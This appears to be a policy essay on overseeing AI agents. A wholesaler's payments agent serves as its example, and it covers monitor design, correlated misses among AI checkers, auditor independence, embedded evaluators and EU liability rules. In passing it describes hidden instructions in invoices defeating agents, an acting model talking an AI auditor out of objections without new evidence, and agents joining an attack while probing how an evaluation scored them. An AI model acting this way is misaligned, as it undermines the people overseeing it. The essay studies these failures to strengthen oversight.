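The third row has a worse problem than cost, because past some point, escalating more payments could make the wholesaler less safe. That row means about 125 escalations per working day, or nearly 50 for each clerk. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused far fewer dangerous commands once they had seen about that many prompts. Security teams already work under this kind of load. Srikumar and Nguyen cite thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and burnout among 71% of staff in security operations centres. Bengio and colleagues also describe work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers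 into approving requests.

The best reply is to focus attention where the risk is. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly, and they complain that engineering budgets currently drive those choices. The wholesaler could let the fixed checks handle payments to long-standing accounts and have its clerks review only new accounts and odd amounts. IMDA adds that approval requests should be short and clear, and that organisations should train reviewers and regularly audit whether their oversight still works.

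Sampling is a less convincing way to save money here. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security as a precedent, where monitoring tools may log one packet in a thousand. At that rate the wholesaler would log 50 of its 50,000 monthly payments. If 85 of the 50,000 were missed violations, as in the earlier illustration, the sample would have about a 92% chance of containing none of them. Payment requests are only a few lines of data each, so the wholesaler could log them all and sample bulkier material, such as the agent's reasoning.

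### Small firms

Even firms with compliance departments have struggled to govern AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, and that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

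Many of these firms also have limited experience with agents that act alone. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The survey covers only the firms that took part, but if regulated financial firms are at this stage, a building-materials wholesaler is unlikely to be ahead of them.

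Good default settings would help a small firm most, because it may never change them. AWS's gateway blocks by default, so a firm that writes no rules gets an agent that can do nothing. Copilot Studio's default is riskier, because the agent goes ahead if an outside checker is too slow. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's Codex starts with network access switched off and can edit files only in its current workspace. But defaults cannot supply the $10,000 limit or the vendor list, and the company that sets the defaults takes over part of the rule-writing.

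Small firms could also share the work. A cloud platform can host the gateway, and an accounting firm or trade association could maintain a standard set of payment rules for many wholesalers. Each wholesaler would set its own limits and decide its own escalations. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, which would let one monitoring tool work across products. FOW (2026) reports that the FCA offers firms a testing environment with computing power and data, live testing with regulatory support, and events on the difficulties smaller firms face. These help a firm prepare, but someone still has to answer the alerts day to day. A mistake in a shared gateway's rules would also affect every member, and the FCA already warns firms against depending too much on one supplier.

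### Pressure to loosen the rules

More skill would not remove the temptation to relax the checks. A manager who hears about wrongful blocks from angry vendors, but seldom about missed violations, has a reason to raise the limit from $10,000 to $25,000. Many Claude Code users weakened or even bypassed their own permission checks. They were approving their own coding work, so a finance department with separate approvers should do better. But Bengio and colleagues cite a similar concern from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that greater autonomy gives users a natural incentive to oversee an agent less.

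The case for the operator is good when the operator would bear the loss. If $18,400 goes to a fraudster, the wholesaler loses the money and the developer may lose only some goodwill, so the wholesaler has more reason to set the limit carefully. The case fails when someone else bears the harm. A lender whose agent wrongly turns down applicants might save money by reviewing fewer refusals. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty is meant to correct for this by requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers.

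An operator can also make its rules harder to loosen. The wholesaler could require its finance director to approve any change to the $10,000 limit, record who asked for it and why, and give every temporary exception an end date. Some loosening is reasonable, and Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But to know whether its agent is reliable enough for a higher limit, the wholesaler would have to look for violations among the payments it allowed, and that work is easy to cut when money is short.

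## The case for an independent third party

The wholesaler could hire an outside company to look for those violations, under a contract that is harder to cut than an internal task. It could go further and let an outside company run the supervisor. That company would decide which payments go through, so it would have to answer within seconds at any hour and would need a live connection to the wholesaler's records. An auditor would only examine the supervisor's decisions afterwards, without blocking any payments.

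The evidence favours outside auditors more than outside supervisors, but both can fail for reasons largely unrelated to ownership. An outsider that uses the same AI model as the agent may miss the same violations, and an auditor that depends on the audited company for income may not report what it finds.

### An outside company that runs the supervisor

The best argument for an independent supervisor is neutrality. Suppose the wholesaler adds a purchasing agent from a second developer and a coding agent from a third. A security company with no stake in any of them could hold all three agents to the same standard and keep one log. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks succeeded more often against Codex than against Claude Code, and an outside supervisor could at least apply the same check to both. Copilot Studio already accepts outside checkers of this kind.

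But the wholesaler's own gateway would be just as neutral between developers. The security company's advantage is its experience with other customers. If a fraudster sends the same false notice of new bank details to 40 wholesalers, each wholesaler sees only one slightly odd email, while the security company can recognise a pattern. A developer could recognise it too, but only among customers of its own agent. The security company can also spread the cost of a night shift over many customers, which matters to a firm that needs only one clerk.

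Freedom from commercial interests is a weaker argument. The security company doesn't profit when an agent finishes more work, as the developer does, and it doesn't have to placate an unpaid vendor. But it wants the wholesaler to renew the contract, so it has much the same reason to loosen the rules as a manager inside the firm. If it worries more about being blamed for a large fraud, it may block too much. A contract could reward it for keeping both kinds of error low, but somebody else would have to measure them.

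The security company would know less than the developer or the wholesaler, because it sees the model's reasoning and the wholesaler's purchase orders only if someone supplies them. Copilot Studio's one-second limit leaves little time to fetch these records. An outside supervisor is therefore better suited to narrow actions with clear facts, such as payments, than to open-ended work.

### An outside company that audits the supervisor

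An auditor can look for missed violations without having to defend the decisions that let them through. Payments don't pass through its systems, so a fault there doesn't delay them. It can work from a sample, and it can report to parties such as the wholesaler's bank or insurer, which have no other way to check the wholesaler's claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the companies that build the most capable models. Many important safety details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret, so publishing everything is impractical. Outsiders are also right to distrust a company that checks its own work. An independent expert can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. In the same way, the wholesaler would never publish its vendor list, but it could show its bank an auditor's report on the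 supervisor.

Audits come late and go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic audits with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. If the accounting-software company replaces the model inside the agent in April, an audit from March may no longer describe the agent that the supervisor monitors.

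### How much a second checker adds

Both proposals assume that a second checker will catch what the first one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, test that assumption with a model that reliability engineers use for parts that fail together. Let pA be the chance that the first checker misses a given violation and pB the chance that the second one does. The chance that both miss it is:

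pApB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the chance that both checkers miss a violation if their misses are unrelated. The second term adds the effect of any correlation between their misses, written ρ (rho). When ρ is 0, a miss by one checker gives no information about whether the other missed too. When ρ is 1, two checkers with the same miss rate always miss the same violations.

If both miss rates are 10%, the first term is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, and the square root comes to 0.09. With ρ at 0.44, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Suppose 500 of the wholesaler's payments break the rules and the first checker misses 50 of them:

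| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Of the first checker's 50 misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 45 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 25 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The second checker has the same accuracy in every row. When the correlation between the two checkers' misses is 0.44, it catches about half of the first checker's misses, compared with 90% when their misses are uncorrelated.

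Ghanem and Al-Bander take the 0.44 correlation from an earlier experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families graded the outputs of other models. Together, the nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges. In the standard formula for correlated votes, *n* judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3. The judges were grading text, so the figure may not carry over to payments, and Ghanem and Al-Bander did not re-examine how the experiment arrived at it.

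Other evidence suggests that models from different companies share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared many models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The problem is older than language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

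Such shared misses have two possible explanations. Some violations may defeat every model of a certain kind, perhaps because one hidden instruction works on all of them, in which case extra checkers of that kind are nearly useless. Or violations may range from easy to hard to catch, in which case each extra checker catches a few more of the hard ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both explanations can fit the same data on pairs of checkers. With nine checkers, however, about 4.6% of violations escape all nine under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second. Finding out which explanation is closer to the truth requires testing at least three checkers on the same violations.

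### A different owner or different technology

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent much like the wholesaler's, which compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and reports anything that doesn't match. They estimate how likely different auditors are to bring a fault to light after the agent has missed it. An auditor has to catch the fault and then report it, so they multiply the two chances:

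| Auditor | Technology | Catches the fault | Reports what it catches | Brings the fault to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External firm paid by the audited company | Same model family as the agent | 9.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different from the agent's | 85.9% | 60% | 51.6% |
| External firm paid by the audited company | Different from the agent's | 85.9% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | Different from the agent's | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

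These results cover the faults that are hardest to detect, such as a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from reporting a mismatch. They also assume that nobody can alter the records unnoticed. In these results, an internal team with different technology is nearly six times as likely to expose a fault as an external firm that uses the agent's model family.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these parameters rather than measuring them, including that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from a cause it shares with the agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Under less generous assumptions about the different technology, the internal team's result falls from 51.6% to 30.6%. It still beats the same-family external firm, and would do so unless the team withheld most of what it caught. The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that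 flagged every payment would look perfect.

The ranking is plausible even if the percentages are unreliable. "Different technology" means AI models from several other vendors plus a fixed program that compares the documents. The fixed program is cheap to run and uses no AI model, so it cannot follow instructions hidden in an invoice. The wholesaler's gateway already does this kind of check when it compares the account number with the vendor list. For such checks, a gateway in the wholesaler's own office may be more independent of the agent than an outside company's AI judge.

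Fixed rules can contain the same mistake as the agent if the same person specified both. For example, if a manager wrongly believes that the payment limit is $100,000 and gives everyone that figure, the agent and the gateway will both apply it. Like fixed rules, a person who rechecks a payment by hand doesn't rely on the agent's model, but people and models may struggle with the same hard cases.

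The wholesaler should therefore ask the security company which model its supervisor uses. Nearly all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on one of three model families, so a security company that picked one of the three at random would choose the same family as a given agent about a third of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise assuming that a supplier that won't name its model uses the same one as the agent.

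AI judges also tend to favour text like their own. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measured bias of 0.52 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 means no bias. This bias matters more when a supervisor reads an agent's justification for an unusual payment than when it checks an account number. A judge from the same model family as the agent may find the justification convincing partly because it would have written something similar.

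Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on whether an acting model's justifications can change an AI auditor's verdict. The auditor reviewed 150 borderline decisions about purchases, system access and the approval of AI models, each backed by some evidence but not enough to satisfy the policy. In most versions of the test, the acting model could reply to the auditor's first verdict. In about 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first but approved the decision after a reply that contained no new evidence, often keeping its objection as a caveat. When the acting model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

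Twenty-five cases is a small sample, and an auditor with a true error rate of 12% would make no mistakes in it about 4% of the time. But the result fits with Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations away from its classifier. Reminding the auditor to rely on evidence and ignore a confident tone cut its error rate from 12% to 4%. A stricter rule would let the auditor withdraw an objection only if it received new evidence or explained why the objection no longer mattered. Such a rule could also lead it to reject good arguments, since a better explanation of the same facts should sometimes change the auditor's judgment.

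### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Catching a violation is of little use if the auditor has a reason not to report it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat requires certain factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' pollution and submit the results to the state regulator. The auditors are legally separate from the factories, but each factory chooses and pays its own.

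The trial ran for two years and covered 473 factories. Roughly half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

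Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, from random assignment or from the auditors' knowledge that someone might repeat their measurements.

The Gujarat results cast doubt on Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an external firm reports 90% of the faults it catches even when the audited company pays it. If 59% of factories broke the limit and the ordinary auditors reported 7% of factories for doing so, those auditors reported at most about 12% of the violations. An external firm that behaved like them, even with the best technology in the model, would report only about 10% of all faults instead of 77%. Gujarat is probably an extreme case, and AI auditors may have more of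 a reputation to protect, but 90% looks optimistic for a firm that the audited company can replace.

The trial is also easier to apply to the wholesaler than to a leading AI laboratory. An engineer can return to a chimney and remeasure the smoke. Similarly, a second accountant can check whether a payment went to an account on the vendor list, whether the amount matched the purchase order and whether anyone approved an exception. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies, by contrast, do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that methods for measuring some of the most serious risks are unsettled.

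A trade association could copy most of the Gujarat design. Its members would pay into a common fund, the association would assign accounting firms at random, and a second firm would repeat a small share of the work. The wholesaler could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and its bank would have more reason to trust the report.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun a partial experiment with outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

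Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

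On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. No AI company owns Accenture, but Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell Claude-based services to large firms.

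Nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds. But making fees independent of findings would probably have changed little in Gujarat, where a factory with an honest auditor could look for another one the following year. The letter's minimum still lets the company under evaluation choose and pay its evaluator, the two powers that the Gujarat trial took away.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is more financially independent of Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties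 to Anthropic's investors and staff.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

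Two METR reports from November show what an outsider can and cannot do with such access. Anthropic says the work behind both began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR received internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also published its less comfortable view that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

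The public could not check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. His concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

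OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them much less access than an employee has. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

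Part of this work comes close to auditing a supervisor. OpenAI says that METR recently stress-tested its monitors by trying to defeat them, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment, whose scope is not yet settled. METR has also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents and found flaws in it. In both cases the agents were working for the developer, not for a customer.

### Investigations after an incident

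Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examine its agents' records. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. The records were so extensive that the three delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these analyses often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

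The investigation still produced evidence that OpenAI's critics could use. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. But relying on AI analysts brings back the common-cause problem. Analysts from the same model family as the agents may overlook the same things.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not enough time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. In July, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind that sets out the questions they should answer and the access they might need. In October, it also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about any limits on access.

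Private interviews matter because an investigator often depends on employees to explain what the records mean. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious with the next investigator. The wholesaler could reduce the same risk by giving its auditor a contractual right to speak to the payments clerks without their manager present.

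### What audit rules cover

Most of the attention in 2026 went to the companies that build frontier models, and most of the proposed rules follow it. Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the audit research organisation AVERI, describe four AI Assurance Levels. The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
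- Level 2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation. These ideas would suit an audit of the wholesaler's supervisor, but the levels themselves concern frontier developers, so they would cover a supervisor that the developer runs but not the wholesaler's gateway.

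The table compares several rules and commitments. In it, "the wholesaler's supervisor" means one that checks the payments agent in daily use.

| Rule or commitment | Whom it covers | Does it require an audit of the wholesaler's supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six technology companies that signed it | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Probably not, since paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use |
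| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated tools for hiring and promotion | No |
| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit | Public bodies that use AI | No |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | No |

Anthropic says that companies pledged in the White House accord of 29 September to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press described the accord as a form of self-policing. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord, which illustrates how much freedom the signatories have to decide what counts as fulfilling it.

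The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems and gives operators some monitoring duties. Some developers can assess such a system themselves before it goes on sale, while others need an outside body. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Act does not address whether the assessor uses the same model as the system it assesses. They also note that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An EU code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not define the term.

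Local Law 144, which has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, is the closest thing to a precedent for auditing AI in everyday use. Under it, an employer's recruitment agent might need an audit while the same employer's payments agent would not. The law's definition of independence covers who the auditor is, but not which model the auditor uses. The UK toolkit has the same gap. It suggests testing by people independent of the project team, so a public body could follow the advice with testers who use the same model as the system they test.

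The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would instead regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. That might help the wholesaler find a competent firm, but the bill would not require it to hire one.

A wholesaler that wants an independent audit of its supervisor will therefore have to arrange one by contract. The pressure to do so is more likely to come from its bank, its insurer or a large customer than from any of these rules.

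### Objections and replies

An outsider that runs the supervisor would receive records of all 50,000 of the wholesaler's monthly payments, along with its vendors' bank details. An attacker who broke into that company could take every customer's records at once. METR, which specialises in AI risk, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

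An auditor may need much less. It could examine a few hundred payments on the wholesaler's premises and leave without a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI companies, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But limits on access also limit what an audit can cover. Anthropic keeps customer data away from METR, which protects customers such as the wholesaler but also prevents METR from examining how Anthropic's supervisor treated those customers' agents.

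Concentration is a harder objection to answer, because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR and Apollo Research each work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular, a security-testing contractor formerly called Pattern Labs, tested models for both companies in 2025. If one of these organisations tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will miss it at each developer it works with. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

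But more customers can make an evaluator more independent. A firm with 50 clients can survive losing one, so it may be less afraid to offend a client than a firm that depends on a single large one. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work with other AI developers and that Anthropic will use other evaluators. The wholesaler would be sensible to choose an auditor whose model and testing method both differ from those of the company that runs its supervisor.

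The last objection is that adding another company lets everyone assume somebody else is responsible. The developer may relax because an outsider checks the agent, the outsider may assume a clerk will notice anything odd, and the clerk may trust a payment that has already passed two checks. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models even when it uses embedded evaluators. The FCA takes a similar position on financial firms that buy AI from others.

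This objection is stronger against an outside supervisor than against an outside auditor. An outside supervisor decides whether payments go through, so if it releases $18,400 to a fraudster, the wholesaler, the security company and the agent's developer may each have a plausible reason to blame the others. An auditor makes no decisions about payments, so nobody can reasonably claim to have relied on it to stop one.

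## Who answers for a supervisor's mistakes

If an outside supervisor releases $18,400 to a fraudster, the wholesaler will usually still owe the real vendor $18,400. It can then try to recover the money from the company that ran the supervisor, and their contract will largely determine how much it gets back. Most payment mistakes follow this pattern whoever runs the software, because the wholesaler owes the vendors. But if a mistake causes physical injury or damages private property, the people harmed can sometimes claim directly from the developer or the outside supplier, even without a contract.

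### Four failures with one invoice

Four things could go wrong with the invoice for the roof tiles:

- Missed fraud: someone posing as the tile maker sends new bank details, and the supervisor allows the payment.
- Wrongful block: the supervisor stops a proper payment, and the tile maker waits an extra 30 days for its money.
- Unanswered escalation: the supervisor refers the payment to a clerk who is on holiday, and nobody else looks at it.
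- Faulty update: a new version of the supervisor stops checking for changed bank accounts, and ten fraudulent payments of $18,400 go out before anyone notices.

Courts have said very little about supervisors for AI agents, so the table applies ordinary contract and negligence rules. It shows which company would probably bear each loss and whom it could pursue for compensation.

| Failure | Developer runs the supervisor | Wholesaler runs it | Outside supplier runs it |
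|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Wholesaler, with a claim against the developer if the check did not work as promised | Wholesaler | Wholesaler, with a claim against the supplier if it was careless or broke the contract |
| Wrongful block | Wholesaler, with a weak claim against the developer | Wholesaler | Wholesaler, with a better claim if the supplier promised a maximum rate of wrongful blocks |
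| Unanswered escalation | Wholesaler, unless the developer's software sent the alert to the wrong place | Wholesaler | Whichever company agreed to answer escalations |
| Faulty update | Developer, up to any limit in the contract | Wholesaler, or the company that sold it the software | Supplier, up to any limit in the contract |

Paying a fraudster does not normally cancel the debt to the vendor, but the vendor may have to share the loss if its own carelessness let the fraudster in. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer wired more than $700,000 to a hacker who had broken into the seller's email. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been better able to prevent the fraud.

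Every supervisor misses some violations, so a missed one does not prove that the supervisor's owner was careless. The wholesaler would have a much stronger claim if the contract required the supervisor to hold every large payment to a changed account and it let one through. If the wholesaler had raised the limit to $25,000 itself, the fault would be its own. If the agent developer had written a bad rule that the outside supplier applied correctly, the wholesaler's claim would be against the developer.

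The wrongful block costs the tile maker only about $150 in interest for 30 days at 10% a year, but far more if it cannot pay its own staff that month. The wholesaler may not have to cover that larger loss, because courts generally limit damages for late payment to what the parties could have foreseen. The tile maker could try suing the supervisor's owner, but the two have no contract, and courts in many countries are reluctant to make a careless company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

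An unanswered escalation can lead to either error. If the payment waits for a person, the tile maker gets its money late, and if the software releases the payment after a time limit, a fraudster may get it. The company that chose the default would share responsibility for a fraudulent payment with an administrator who knew about the setting and didn't change it.

The wholesaler's best claim is over the faulty update, because it may have had no chance to test or refuse a new version of hosted software. The claim is weaker if the developer or supplier sent a warning and the wholesaler ignored it for a week.

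### What the EU's AI Act asks of each party

The AI Act places duties on the companies behind high-risk AI systems. Paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use, but hiring is, so suppose the wholesaler also has an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

The Act splits oversight of that agent between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the operator. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the operator to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot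 override. A supervisor that the agent cannot switch off would fit that description.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duties while the system is in use. As the operator, the wholesaler must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the wholesaler has reason to think that using the agent as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay.

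An unanswered escalation would therefore count mainly against the wholesaler. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many firms point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show that a manager was responsible for the hiring agent, but not that she had time to read its alerts or permission to turn it off. The wholesaler would have a partial defence if the developer had badly underestimated, in its instructions, how many reviewers the agent needed.

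An operator can also become the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives that role to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the wholesaler used its general-purpose agent to rank job applicants as well as handle email, it would take on the developer's duties, including designing human oversight.

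The original developer must then help by providing technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be converted to a high-risk use. This makes the duty easy to avoid, since one sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the operators who ignore that sentence are probably the ones who most need the help.

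Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places duties on an outside company that runs the supervisor. Article 25 covers it indirectly, by requiring a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the provider on the information, technical access and help it will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made breaches of this rule, and of the original developer's duty to help, punishable by a fine. It remains unclear whether attaching an outside supervisor could count as a substantial modification. If it did, the company that attached it could become the provider of the whole system.

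Under the same regulation, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The wholesaler could therefore buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and lawfully use it for some time without these duties. The exemption may not last long because developers update agents so often, but the regulation leaves room for argument over which updates are significant.

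A breach of these articles can lead to a fine, but a fine does not compensate a rejected applicant.

### When software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) aims to compensate people harmed by defective products by making manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date.

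The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. A supervisor sold as an online service can therefore be a defective product. But none of the four payment failures would qualify for compensation. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used exclusively for work. Even if the tile maker were one self-employed person, a late payment would be a purely financial loss.

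Consumer products are another matter. Suppose a family uses an agent to organise the files on its home computer, and a faulty update to the developer's supervisor lets the agent delete ten years of photographs. The family could claim the cost of recovering them, unless it had a backup that it could restore for free. Several parts of the directive would help it:

- A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so the date of sale does not end the developer's responsibility.
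- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, so a developer whose agent asks for approval a hundred times a day could not easily blame the user who clicked "yes" on the hundred-and-first.

The directive is less clear about supervisors from another company. A developer answers for an outside component if it authorises the connection or presents the component as part of its product, but not merely because it made the connection technically possible or recommended certain brands. Microsoft would probably answer for a defect in its own Defender product when Defender checks a Copilot Studio agent, but perhaps not for a defect in another company's checker that uses the same connection. The family could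 then claim from the company that made the checker.

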